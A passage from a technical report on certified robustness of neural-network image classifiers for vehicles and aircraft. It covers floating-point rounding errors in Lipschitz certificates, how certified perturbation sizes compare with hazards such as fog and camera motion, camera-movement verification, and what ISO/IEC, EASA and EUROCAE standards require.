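An adversary who chooses the weights can make the certifier issue false certificates. Murray altered each network so that very large intermediate values cancel out before the final scores. In real arithmetic, this hardly changes the predictions and doesn't change the Lipschitz constants. In float32, the cancellation leaves rounding errors about a million times larger than before. The altered MNIST network still had 98.33% clean accuracy, and the Dafny certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a perturbation size of 0.3. Murray's search refuted 24 of those certificates, as well as 2.5% of the certificates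 for Fashion MNIST and 7.9% for CIFAR-10. The search can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

### Adding an allowance for rounding

A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve this problem, because the errors don't shrink as two inputs get closer. Murray keeps the constant of the ideal network and subtracts separate allowances for rounding. For each rival class, the check requires

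computed margin − L · ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where L bounds how fast the gap between the two scores can change. The argument has three steps:

1. The margin that the computer reports for the original image differs from the ideal margin by at most E₁.
2. The ideal margin falls by at most L · ε between the original image and any changed image within ε.
3. The reported margin for the changed image differs from its ideal margin by at most E₂, which must cover every image within ε.

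For the stop sign with a margin of 0.34, the Lipschitz term at ε = 36/255 uses up 0.20, which leaves 0.14 for the two rounding allowances. The certificate holds if they total 0.02 but fails if they total 0.15.

Murray computes the allowances layer by layer. Each layer magnifies the error it receives by at most roughly its spectral norm, and adds a new error that grows with the number of inputs and the size of the values being rounded. The method also checks at each layer that no value can exceed the largest number the format can store.

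These worst-case allowances can be far larger than the real errors. Before deployment, an engineer can tighten them by running the network on an image a second time in float64, which keeps 53 binary digits. The difference between the two runs gives the error on that image, apart from a very small allowance for float64's own rounding. Float64 also speeds up Gram iteration. Computing the bounds for the CIFAR-10 network in float64, with its rounding tracked, takes 19.5 seconds instead of 19 hours and gives almost identical results.

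The new check rejected every false certificate Murray found. It certified nothing on the networks with adversarial weights, so an engineer would see immediately that something was wrong.

### The cost, and a comparison with ERAN

ERAN is a bound-propagation verifier that also accounts for rounding. Murray knows of no other public tool that does this and has been shown to work on networks of this size. The table gives certified robust accuracy for five image classifiers running in float32. The EMNIST networks recognise handwritten characters in 62 or 47 classes.

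| Network | Lipschitz, rounding ignored | Lipschitz, rounding included | With float64 measurements | ERAN, rounding ignored | ERAN, rounding partly included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% | 49.4% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% | 41.3% | 3.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 52.1% |
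| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 54.5% | 0.7% |

The Lipschitz method loses at most three points on four of the networks when rounding is allowed for, but 19 points on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the L2 norm of the input, which is about 207 times the certified ε for a CIFAR-10 picture, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. Network size does not explain the difference, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses less than one point. The loss would probably be larger still for camera images unless ε grew too, because a 224 × 224 colour picture of similar brightness has seven times the L2 norm of a CIFAR-10 picture.

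ERAN's own float32 mode certified almost nothing except on MNIST. Murray therefore modified it to count only part of the rounding, which favours ERAN but means the results in its last column are not sound proofs. ERAN also had an easier task, because it works in the L-infinity norm and Murray gave it a set of changes that fits inside the L2 ball. It still lost most of its certificates on three of the five networks. ERAN adds a rounding allowance to every multiplication in its analysis, and these allowances build up through the layers. It took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor, while Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. In float64, neither tool lost any certificates to rounding.

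The comparison comes from the developer of one of the tools and covers only networks trained for Lipschitz certification, so it doesn't show that ERAN would do worse on other networks.

### What nobody has verified yet

Murray checked the mathematics with Rocq, a program that verifies each step of a proof. The certifier itself is about 2,000 lines of ordinary Python. Its core reproduces the Dafny certifier's results on three networks, but no proof connects the code to the theorems. The tool that handles rounding therefore lacks some of the assurance that Dafny provided.

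The certifier covers only dense ReLU networks. Murray expects the theory to extend to convolutions and, with some extra terms, to residual connections and activation functions whose computation involves rounding. The theory does not yet cover fused operations, which combine several calculations into one, or the reduced-precision arithmetic of specialised chips.

This leaves out the largest certified networks. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, which has only eight binary digits, and Brau and colleagues note that the validity of its constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Murray's method gives useful results only if a layer has far fewer than 2^p inputs, where p is the format's number of binary digits. For a layer computed entirely in bfloat16, 2^p is 256. Even in float16, which has 11 digits, the method certified no images on any of the networks tested. Many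 chips multiply in a short format and add in float32, which should reduce the error, but Murray leaves analyzing such chips to future work.

*TorchLean* (2026) addresses the gap between proof and program differently. It defines a network once in Lean, a proof language, with explicit rounding rules, and uses that definition for both execution and verification. It also checks certificates from outside tools against the same definition. The low-level routines for fast numerical work remain unverified.

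### Questions for an assessor

An assessor should first check whether each approximation errs high or low. The tool must never underestimate the Lipschitz constant or overestimate the margin. If it uses power iteration, its developers should state how many steps it runs and how much they allow for the error from stopping early. If it assumes a Lipschitz constant of 1 because the layers are orthogonal, they should measure how far the final, stored weights are from orthogonal.

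The certificate's reliability also depends on whether it accounts for rounding in both the certifier and the network. Using exact fractions in the certifier doesn't protect against rounding in the network. Murray's results suggest that, for an ordinary float32 network trained in-house, rounding in the network is a minor concern at normal perturbation sizes, and a false certificate is more likely to come from a wrong algorithm or a bug.

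That judgement depends on where the weights came from. If a supplier provided them or the developers downloaded them, the assessor can't assume the rounding errors are small. Accuracy and Lipschitz constants look normal even in the networks Murray altered. The developers should either run a check that includes rounding or show a controlled record of training from start to finish.

Finally, the certificate has to describe the program that runs in the vehicle. Murray found that TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library, replaces extremely small float32 results with zero, which departs from the standard floating-point rules. An extended version of the theory covers this, but Murray has not yet checked that version in Rocq. Ladner and colleagues note that a borderline counterexample can be valid with one runtime and invalid with another, so the competition now fixes the software version.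 For the same reason, a certificate should name the runtime, its version and the hardware.

Quantization stores weights, and often intermediate values, as short integers to save time and memory. This produces a different network that needs its own certificate. For example, an orthogonal layer that rotates its input by 45 degrees has weights of 0.7071 and −0.7071. Rounding them to the nearest multiple of 1/127, as an 8-bit format might, gives ±0.7087 and raises the layer's Lipschitz constant from 1 to 1.002. Over 20 such layers the constant becomes 1.045, so a certificate that still assumes 1 overstates every radius by 4.5%. Recomputing the bound from the quantized weights corrects the error from rounding the weights. Rounding the intermediate values adds jumps that no Lipschitz constant covers, so it needs a separate allowance like Murray's.

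## Do certified perturbations match the hazards a perception system meets?

A certificate's guarantee applies only to images within a stated distance of the original. Fog, glare and a moving camera mostly produce images far beyond that distance, so even a certificate free of bugs and rounding errors can fail to cover the hazards a perception system meets.

### Which hazards fit inside the ball

Researchers often test classifiers on artificially corrupted images. The standard collection comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and noise, at five levels of severity. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) reports the average L2 size of these corruptions on CIFAR-10 images. The mildest fog averages 2.81,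 about 20 times the usual benchmark radius of 36/255 (0.141). The smallest average, 0.43 for the mildest defocus blur, is about three times that radius.

The table's sizes for fog and blur are these measured averages, from the mildest level to the most severe. The other sizes are calculated for simple invented cases.

| Hazard | Example on a 32 × 32 colour picture | L2 size | Within 36/255? | Within 1? |
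|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint sensor noise | Half a grey level per value | 0.11 | Yes | Yes |
| Fog | Benchmark fog | 2.8 to 10.2 | No | No |
| Glare | A 4 × 4 patch brightened by 0.5 | 3.5 | No | No |
| Defocus blur | Benchmark blur | 0.4 to 3.0 | No | Mildest level only |
| Motion blur | Benchmark blur | 2.4 to 5.0 | No | No |
| Camera motion | A vertical edge with a contrast of 0.5 moves one pixel sideways | 4.9 | No | No |
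| Occlusion | An 8 × 8 patch changes by 0.5 | 6.9 | No | No |
| Sticker | A 3 × 3 patch changes by 0.5 | 2.6 | No | No |
| Unfamiliar object | There is no original picture to measure from | – | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Fog changes almost every pixel value, and the changes add up. Glare, occlusion and stickers affect fewer pixels but change them a lot; turning a single pixel from black to white has an L2 size of 1.73. Camera motion also causes a large L2 change, because the norm compares pixels at the same position. If a sign moves by one pixel, a person sees the same sign, but pixel values change a lot along every sharp edge.

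A sign classifier has to choose one of its sign classes even when the camera captures an unfamiliar object, such as an advertising board, and this wrong answer may have a large certified radius.

L2 size is also a poor guide to how much a corruption reduces accuracy. Fog and increased brightness have similar L2 sizes, but Kireev and colleagues found that fog reduces accuracy much more. For elastic distortion, which bends the picture, the average L2 size falls from 7.4 to 4.8 as severity rises.

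### Why a larger radius is not the answer

Training a classifier to have a certified radius large enough to include fog would also make it ignore some changes to what the picture shows, because a ball includes changes in every direction. Suppose that turning the 3 into an 8 on a distant "30" sign takes a change of 0.5 in every colour value of four pixels. This change has an L2 size of 1.7, which is smaller than that of the mildest fog. A classifier with a certified radius of 2.8 at the original picture would therefore read the "80" sign as "30".

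Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this error on handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They chose a classifier with a certified robust accuracy of 87% for L-infinity changes of up to 0.4. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the closest training picture of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the test digit within the 0.4 limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

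Forty people then labelled the altered images. At least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the manual ones. The classifier kept the original label for 96% of the automatic alterations, so it agreed with the people on only 63% of them. It agreed with the people on 12% of the manual alterations.

The proof behind the 87% was correct, but the assumption that a change of 0.4 never alters the true label was false. The theorem by Mangal and colleagues on certified robust accuracy depends on the same kind of assumption.

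This error is unlikely for large objects at the L2 radii that Lipschitz certificates reach today. In two ImageNet examples, Tramèr and colleagues needed L2 changes of 19 and 22 to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple and a hermit crab with a strawberry. But they point out that a small L2 change can hide a small object, so the error is more of a concern for distant signs. Before choosing a radius, an engineer should measure the L2 distance between images that differ only in what the sign means, with the sign at the smallest size the vehicle must read.

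Replacing the L2 norm with a measure closer to human judgement doesn't fully solve the problem either. If a measure always placed pictures with the same true label closer together than pictures with different labels, one could classify any new picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled example. Tramèr and colleagues therefore conclude that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself. Mangal and colleagues add that if a second neural network judges similarity, an attacker could fool both networks at once.

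### Does robustness extend beyond the ball?

Training a network to resist small changes might help it handle larger natural ones, even where no proof applies. Kireev and colleagues tested this with adversarial training at an L2 size of only 0.1. Average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 74.6% to 83.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.1% to 93.6%. The benefit extended to changes more than ten times larger than those used in training.

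The average hides losses on fog and low contrast, where accuracy fell even at the smallest training radius tested. More robustness to small changes also did not bring more robustness to corruptions. Training at an L-infinity size of 1/255 gave 82.7% accuracy on corrupted images, but training at the common benchmark size of 8/255 gave 73.8%, slightly worse than ordinary training. On 100 ImageNet classes, adversarial training in the L2 norm raised accuracy on corrupted images by less than one point, from 47.5% to 48.4%.

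AugMix, which trains the network on mixtures of altered pictures, did better. One version also rewards consistent predictions across these pictures, and it reached 88.6% accuracy on the corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures without any adversarial training. Training for small-norm robustness can therefore help prepare a network for weather and blur, but it isn't necessary.

Those networks had no certificates. For networks with certificates, the results are just as uneven:

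- *CTBENCH* (2024) tested certified training, which includes a robustness proof in the training objective, on corrupted handwritten digits. It greatly improved accuracy on some corruptions and significantly reduced it on others. It failed to help with brightness.
- *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) found that classifiers certified by randomized smoothing deteriorated drastically on brightness, fog, frost, snow and contrast. Adversarially trained networks coped well with the same pictures, so the pictures were not simply too hard.
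- *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) reports that the average certified radius of a standard smoothed classifier fell from 0.392 on the mildest corruptions to 0.298 on the most severe.

Some of this loss is unavoidable in fog. If fog halves the contrast of two pictures in the same way, it also halves the distance between them. When the pictures have different predicted classes, their certified radii can't add up to more than that distance, so this limit halves too. Restoring the contrast before classification doesn't help, because doubling every difference also doubles the Lipschitz constant of the whole system. Subtracting the average brightness, the remedy described earlier for a uniform brightness shift, doesn't increase that constant.

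Robustness to one corruption may not help with another. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a network on blurred images made little or no difference to its accuracy on noisy ones, and vice versa. An engineer therefore has to test each hazard separately, including for a 1-Lipschitz classifier, since these experiments used other kinds of networks.

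### Does certification make a classifier secure?

In *Position* (2025), Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security and may even harm it. Mangal and colleagues had defended certification two years earlier. Much of what the two groups say is compatible, and they disagree mainly about what limits an attacker.

Cullen and colleagues start from the premise that a certificate can belong to a wrong prediction or to a picture that someone has already manipulated. This is correct, because a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, and a stable prediction can be wrong. Their example is a classifier that gives every picture the same class with the same confidence, which makes it useless even though it certifies every picture.

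Mangal and colleagues prove that if a classifier abstains whenever it can't certify an image at radius ε, no attack of size ε or less can change its answer and still get a certificate. The original image lies within ε of the manipulated one, so a certificate for the manipulated image also covers the original, and the classifier must assign both the same class.

Both certificates can be true if the two pictures are far enough apart. Suppose the original stop sign has a certified radius of 0.24, and the manipulated picture is certified as "speed limit" with a radius of 0.30. Regions certified for different labels can't overlap, so the attacker must have changed the picture by at least 0.54. Vo, Haq and colleagues demonstrated attacks of this general kind in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*. They manipulated pictures so that classifiers mislabelled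 them but still issued certificates that were true as stated.

So the protection depends on whether something keeps the attacker within ε, and Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction can't change if something does. It is hard to see what would limit an attacker in this way when the target is a road vehicle. ε is usually kept small so that a person comparing the original and altered pictures shouldn't notice the change, but nobody compares them while the car is moving. Mangal and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which patches on stop signs led a classifier to read them as speed limit signs. On whether attackers stay within ε, Cullen and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument when the attack is physical. The theorem remains useful against an attacker who can make only small changes to the digital picture.

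Advocates of certification also argue that small-norm robustness is a minimal requirement. Mangal and colleagues compare a fragile network to one that recognises dogs by the tennis balls next to them. If a meaningless pattern can change the answer, the network must be relying on something other than the object. This is a good reason to distrust a fragile classifier, and a convincing reason to require small-norm robustness wherever an attacker can alter pixels. It is a weaker reason to require it for bad weather, given how well AugMix did without adversarial training.

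Certification adds something to testing because a certificate also covers attacks within the certified ball that nobody has invented yet. Benchmark results for 1-Lipschitz networks support the argument that certification is mainly useful when training prepares the network for it, because checks fast enough to run on every prediction are otherwise too loose.

Certificates can also help an attacker. As Cullen and colleagues note, an attacker who sees the certified radius knows which region contains no adversarial examples and can search elsewhere. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. Hiding the radius doesn't prevent an attacker from making the certification check fail on purpose so that the classifier abstains, an attack that Mangal and colleagues mention. For a vehicle that brakes when it has no classification, repeated abstentions could be as disruptive as wrong answers.

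Cullen and colleagues also complain that engineers lack criteria for choosing a method. The VNN-COMP competition does not compare Lipschitz methods with smoothing, and researchers rarely compare how much memory, time and parallel computing methods need. A radius of 2 also means little unless the engineer knows how close the pictures of other classes are. The complaint is still largely fair, although Massena and colleagues have since compared the speed and certified share of Lipschitz certificates and smoothing on street scenes, for a few tasks.

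They also worry that people read too much into the word "guaranteed" and neglect other protections. This is plausible, but the user studies they cite concern privacy guarantees, not robustness certificates. They consider the objection that a partial improvement is still an improvement, and answer that false confidence could cancel it out. Settling this would require studying how engineers and managers use certificates. Meanwhile, stating the norm, the radius and the assumed limit on the attacker in every claim takes very little effort.

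### Certifying a camera movement

Mangal and colleagues point out that methods developed for norm balls also work on physical quantities, so a guarantee doesn't have to describe changes pixel by pixel. For example, an engineer can limit the angle of a rotation instead of its L2 size.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, apply this idea to a camera that turns or moves. A homography is the transformation that relates two views of the same flat surface, such as a traffic sign or a runway. The method needs a flat scene with nothing in front of it and a camera with known lens distortion. It works as follows:

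1. Describe the movement by a matrix, H = K(R − t·nᵀ/d)K⁻¹. K contains the camera's focal length and image centre, R is its rotation, t is the shift in its position, and n and d give the direction and distance of the surface.
2. For each pixel in the new view, use the inverse of H to find the matching point in the original picture.
3. Calculate the pixel's new value from the four original pixels nearest to that point. The value is now a function of the camera movement.
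4. Enclose this function between straight lines that hold for the whole range of movement.
5. Give the lines for all the pixels to a verifier, which checks whether any picture between them can change the predicted class.

For a camera that turns sideways by an angle ψ, step 2 has a simple form. If a pixel lies w pixels to the right of the image centre, its matching point in the original lies at

f · (f sin ψ + w cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − w sin ψ)

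pixels from the centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. For the central pixel, w is 0 and the distance is f · tan ψ. With a focal length of 100 pixels, turning the camera by 1 degree moves this point by 1.7 pixels, and turning it by 5 degrees moves it by 8.7. In one of the paper's examples, a single pixel on a traffic sign goes from black to white to grey as the camera turns through 10 degrees.

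**Making the lines safe.** Step 4 begins with a guess. The program calculates the pixel value at a number of angles and fits lines to these samples, but the true curve may cross a line between two samples. The program therefore needs the largest possible crossing, and this is where the Lipschitz constant comes in. If the crossing changes by at most L per degree, then between two angles it can't exceed

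(crossing at one end + crossing at the other end)/2 + L · (distance between the angles)/2.

Suppose L is 0.2 per degree, and the crossings at two angles half a degree apart are 0.02 and 0. The crossing between them could be as large as 0.01 + 0.05, or 0.06. The program checks the midpoint and finds a crossing of 0.005, which lowers the limits for the two halves to 0.0375 and 0.0275. With a tolerance of 0.01, the program can ignore any interval whose limit is below 0.03, the largest crossing found so far plus the tolerance. It discards the second half and keeps splitting the first. When no intervals remain, it moves the whole line by the largest crossing found plus the tolerance, which is 0.03 unless it has found a larger crossing. This guarantees that the line stays on the correct side of the curve.

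This Lipschitz constant belongs to the image transformation, not to the network, and limits how fast a pixel value can change as the camera moves. The verifier, VENUS, checks the network by complete search instead of computing a Lipschitz bound for it and dividing a margin by that bound. A network with a very large Lipschitz constant can therefore still pass.

### Results on signs and runways

Durand and colleagues tested networks from the VNN-COMP benchmarks on 100 images from each of three datasets. The table gives the share of images for which the verifier proved that the correct prediction would not change.

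| Camera movement | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls by up to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Tilts up or down by up to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Turns sideways by up to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Moves forward by up to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Moves sideways by up to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Moves vertically by up to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

The verifier ran out of time on 178 of the traffic-sign problems and left them undecided, so the zeros for traffic signs do not mean that every movement changes the prediction. For digits, the share fell as the range of movement grew, from 76% when the camera turned by up to 1 degree to 25% for up to 5 degrees and zero for up to 10.

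The case study that matters most for safety is a classifier that detects whether a runway is visible, which could help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach or go around. The method certified 16% of test images for camera movements of 10 centimetres, and only 1% for rotations of 1 degree. In the conference abstract, Durand and colleagues call this the first formal verification of a vision-based landing system under such changes, but the network they tested doesn't guide the aircraft.

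These ranges are tiny for an aircraft, which travels 10 centimetres in about 1.4 milliseconds at 70 metres per second. Covering one kilometre of an approach in 10-centimetre steps would require 10,000 certified images, even without allowing for any sideways movement or rotation.

The low percentages are weak evidence against the method, because the runway classifier had no robustness training. They also don't prove that the classifier fails on the pictures the verifier rejected. The lines enclose some combinations of pixel values that no camera movement produces, and the verifier may have rejected a picture because of one of them.

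A moving camera also sees things beyond the edge of the original picture, and the method has to invent them. The main experiments filled these areas with black. Filling them with a mirror image instead raised the certified share on CIFAR-10 from 34% to 42% for sideways turns of up to 2.5 degrees, but made no difference for traffic signs.

The calculation is too slow for a vehicle to run on every frame, so the results can serve only as evidence from a test set. For in-plane rotations of up to 5 degrees, computing the lines for one CIFAR-10 picture took 99 seconds on a laptop. The earlier method it builds on, which handled only two-dimensional changes, took 910 seconds.

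### Other physical changes

Several other methods certify physical changes directly. DeepG, introduced by Balunović and colleagues in 2019, also turns a range of movement into limits on pixel values, but only for two-dimensional changes such as rotating the picture. Transformation-specific smoothing (TSS) adapts randomized smoothing by taking a vote over randomly transformed copies of a picture. If the copies have different amounts of blur, for example, it certifies a range of blur instead of an L2 radius. Like ordinary smoothing, TSS needs a lot of computation and gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Durand and colleagues describe a related method that smooths over camera movements and can handle scenes that aren't flat, but it requires a three-dimensional model of the scene.

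All of these guarantees require a formula for the hazard. Blur, brightness and rotation have fairly good ones. VHAGaR, described earlier, can also handle a black square covering part of the picture, but only on small networks. Real fog, glare and dirt vary in ways that a simple formula doesn't capture, so a proof about simulated fog still needs road tests to show that the simulation is realistic. Unfamiliar objects have no original picture to transform, so a vehicle needs a separate monitor for them, and the monitor's error rate becomes part of the evidence.

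## What do safety standards and regulators ask for?

None of the published standards and rules described below sets a minimum certified radius or requires a Lipschitz certificate. Most leave the developer to choose the disturbance, set a threshold and justify both. A certificate can count as evidence in several places if the developer can explain why its norm and radius suit the hazard.

### Proof in ISO/IEC 24029-2

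The closest match is ISO/IEC 24029-2, a voluntary international industry standard on proving the robustness of neural networks. According to its introduction, statistics can demonstrate that a system keeps its performance under varying conditions, but "proving it requires some form of formal analysis" (ISO/IEC, 2023). Such analysis uses formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying a system and proving that it meets a requirement.

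The standard covers stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. The full text is available only for purchase, but the free preview lists these four properties. A public draft of the standard defines stability and sensitivity (ISO/IEC, 2022), and a public draft of its companion, 24029-3, describes relevance and reachability (ISO/IEC, 2025).

| Property | Question it answers | What a Lipschitz bound contributes |
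|---|---|---|
| Stability | Does the output stay the same when the input varies? | A certified radius for the predicted class |
| Sensitivity | How much does the output vary? | A limit on how far the scores can move |
| Relevance | Which parts of the input influence the output, and is that acceptable? | Nothing direct, since a person has to judge the answer |
| Reachability | Can a system that acts on the network's outputs end up in a given set of states? | A limit on each output, which a model of the whole system could use |

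To phrase a stability property, a developer can ask either whether the variation stays under a threshold or what the largest stable domain is. The developer can answer the first question with the minimum certified margin. For the stop sign with a certified radius of 0.24, the answer to the second is a ball of radius at least 0.24.

The 2022 draft requires a stability criterion to define the inputs and outputs it covers and to hold throughout that domain, not just on a set of examples. A certificate meets this requirement for the ball around one image. The draft also warns that such local guarantees do not extend to other samples. Global properties do, but they are harder to specify when individual inputs, such as pixels, have no meaning on their own.

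The published standard has headings for solvers, abstract interpretation (which includes the bound propagation described earlier), reachability analysis and model checking, but none for Lipschitz methods. A proven Lipschitz bound still fits the general definition of a formal method. It can produce two of the three outcomes that ISO/IEC lists, a proof or an inconclusive result, but never a counterexample. A developer who relies on such a bound should therefore expect to have to justify its use to an assessor.

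### Where the word "Lipschitz" does appear

The December 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 covers statistical methods. It includes an example that uses extreme value theory to estimate a local Lipschitz constant, much as CLEVER does. The draft recommends such methods only for comparing models, and advises against using them "in isolation as an absolute assessment of the robustness".

That advice is sound for an estimate of the Lipschitz constant, which can fall below the true value, but it should not be applied to a proven upper bound. An assessor who searches both documents for "Lipschitz" could easily make that mistake, so a safety case should state whether its number is an estimate or a proven bound, and cite part 2 if it is a proven bound.

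The draft's guidance on process is more useful. The developer must specify the perturbations at the start of the project, and should describe their type, variability and intensity. The developer must also set a threshold before the assessment, based on the task and conditions of use, and justify it in the documentation. The draft contains no default values.

Some of its other requirements suit Lipschitz certificates well:

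- The developer must test meaningful combinations of perturbations as well as each one separately. L2 sizes can't exceed their sum when two changes occur together. If noise has a size of at most 0.11 and compression adds at most 0.10, the stop sign's radius of 0.24 covers both at once.
- If deployment changes the arithmetic or the software, the assessment must take account of the effect, including any reordering of calculations. Murray's rounding allowances address part of this.
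- During operation, the developer must regularly collect representative data and check them against the original thresholds. The share of pictures with a large enough certified radius needs no labels, so a vehicle could report it continuously. A fall in that share would be a warning, although it would not reveal whether accuracy had changed.

### EASA's objectives for a trained model

Aviation has the most detailed guidance. Conventional aviation software standards assume that engineers write requirements and trace each piece of code back to them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the standards' shortcomings for AI to the shift towards data-driven development. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is addressing these shortcomings with "learning assurance", a set of objectives for the data, the training and the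 trained model.

Objective LM-02 in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning requires the applicant, the company seeking approval for a system, to set metrics and acceptable levels for robustness and stability. EASA gives no figures because the levels "generally depend on the use case". For stability, though, the perturbation "should be representative of the ODD" (operational design domain).

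This objective therefore provides no basis for using the usual benchmark radius of 36/255. An applicant would have to start from a measured disturbance, such as the noise of the actual camera.

Two further objectives divide the verification work:

- LM-12 concerns stability under anticipated fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise. The applicant must cover the whole operational design domain, including edge and corner cases.
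- LM-13 concerns robustness in adverse conditions. EASA's examples are snow and fog, and it also asks for test cases from outside the expected data and for adversarial ones.

Lipschitz certificates fit LM-12 much better than LM-13, because sensor noise can lie inside a certified ball but fog does not. For the adversarial part of LM-13, certificates can at least narrow the search for attacks.

EASA calls formal methods a "promising" means of compliance with LM-13, but says that current research limits them to local evaluations. This limit is less severe for a global Lipschitz bound, because the minimum certified margin applies to every image from the camera. The applicant must still show that the system answers correctly and often enough across the operational design domain.

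#### From test pictures to operation

In Objective LM-04, EASA asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse a model may perform in operation than in development. One classical bound depends on the model's VC dimension, a measure of how complex a pattern the model can fit. For a VC dimension of one million, the formula in the concept paper gives a bound below five percentage points only with more than 3.5 billion training examples. EASA concludes that such bounds are often too large for neural networks. Like a loose Lipschitz bound, they are true but of little use.

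As an alternative, EASA for now accepts a bound from a large test set, which doesn't depend on the model's complexity. This also works for certified robust accuracy, because each picture either counts toward it or doesn't. Suppose a classifier has a certified robust accuracy of 78% on 3,000 independent test pictures. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, its certified robust accuracy on the population is at least 75.8% with 95% confidence.

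The calculation assumes that nobody used those pictures to improve the network. EASA warns that changing the data or training after a poor test result may invalidate the test set. The decision procedure given earlier retrains the network when too few pictures are certified, so an applicant who follows it needs a new test set for the final measurement.

EASA also asks the applicant to assess how any pruning, quantization or later conversion for the target hardware affects the model's behaviour. This is another reason to certify the version that runs on the aircraft.

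### What EASA's research projects add

In 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on an industrial example, a deep-learning model that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment (EASA, *IPC Project ForMuLA*). Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimates, so an error would not directly affect an aircraft in flight.

The project used formal methods, supported by statistics, to assess data quality and to verify stability, robustness and intended behaviour. This is practical evidence that proofs can help to meet EASA's objectives, but it is weaker evidence for camera systems. The partners report that the tools need further development to scale, particularly to models with many inputs, and a camera image supplies thousands of inputs. They also chose not to recommend specific methods or tools.

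A Lipschitz bound is simpler to apply to an estimator than to a classifier, because there is no margin to consider. Suppose the bound is 20 hours of bearing life per unit of input change, and sensor noise has an L2 norm of at most 0.5. The noise can then change the estimate by at most 10 hours, which the engineer can compare directly with the maintenance schedule.

ForMuLA fed into the third task of a larger project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), which EASA launched in 2022 with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. According to EASA, another of the project's three tasks dealt with whether data are complete and representative and how to handle corner cases. Any certified accuracy measured on a test set depends on both. EASA expected MLEAP's results to refine its guidance on robustness and generalisation bounds.

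EASA project slides list Numalis, which develops formal methods for AI, as an editor of an ISO/IEC standard on AI robustness. Neither project created requirements, but both may influence which methods assessors recognise.

### ED-324 and the aviation rules in preparation

The first dedicated industry standard for machine learning in aviation is still a draft. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, calls it ED-324, and its American partner SAE calls it ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave the third quarter of 2026. EUROCAE's current working group page, *WG-114*, lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

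According to the 2025 presentation, which is based on the seventh draft, the first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and don't change afterwards. It also excludes the most critical functions, going no higher than design assurance level C on a scale where A is the most demanding.

Which systems this excludes depends on the aircraft. According to EUROCAE, a function whose failure would be catastrophic requires level A on a large passenger aircraft but may require only level C on many small ones. The standard might therefore cover a vision system that could cause a crash if it is on a light aircraft, but not if it is on an airliner.

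The presentation gives no specific objective or figure for robustness. SAE International and EUROCAE describe a performance-based approach, in which safety depends on thresholds and accepted error rates, and requirements are set at system level. Certified robust accuracy could be one such performance measure if a system requirement called for stability under a stated disturbance. The first issue does not cover information security, so an argument about deliberate attacks would need another basis. EUROCAE is preparing a separate report on security.

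ED-324 will be voluntary, but its developers want authorities to recognise it as a means of compliance, an accepted way to satisfy a rule. EUROCAE reports that EASA has already referred to the draft in a proposal on AI assurance. The proposal is a formal consultation document containing what EASA calls "detailed specifications on artificial intelligence (AI) trustworthiness".

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as planning a second proposal that would link this general framework to existing aviation rules. Assurance requirements would vary with an AI system's authority and its effect on safety. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, September 2026) reported that EASA was moving towards requirements for specific domains.

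Regulators can also act before general rules exist by issuing a special condition, which adds requirements for a design whose novel features the existing rules don't cover. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* is one example, prompted by proposals to include deep-learning networks in systems undergoing certification. Applicants must meet any special condition that applies to them, so special conditions are one way guidance on learning assurance could become binding on a particular project.

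In June 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a research report covering work from 2021 to 2024. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, so it offers no threshold for a robustness certificate to meet. It also assesses run-time assurance, which monitors a system in operation and can hand control to a safer fallback. A robustness certificate computed for each image could be one trigger for that handover.

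### Road vehicles

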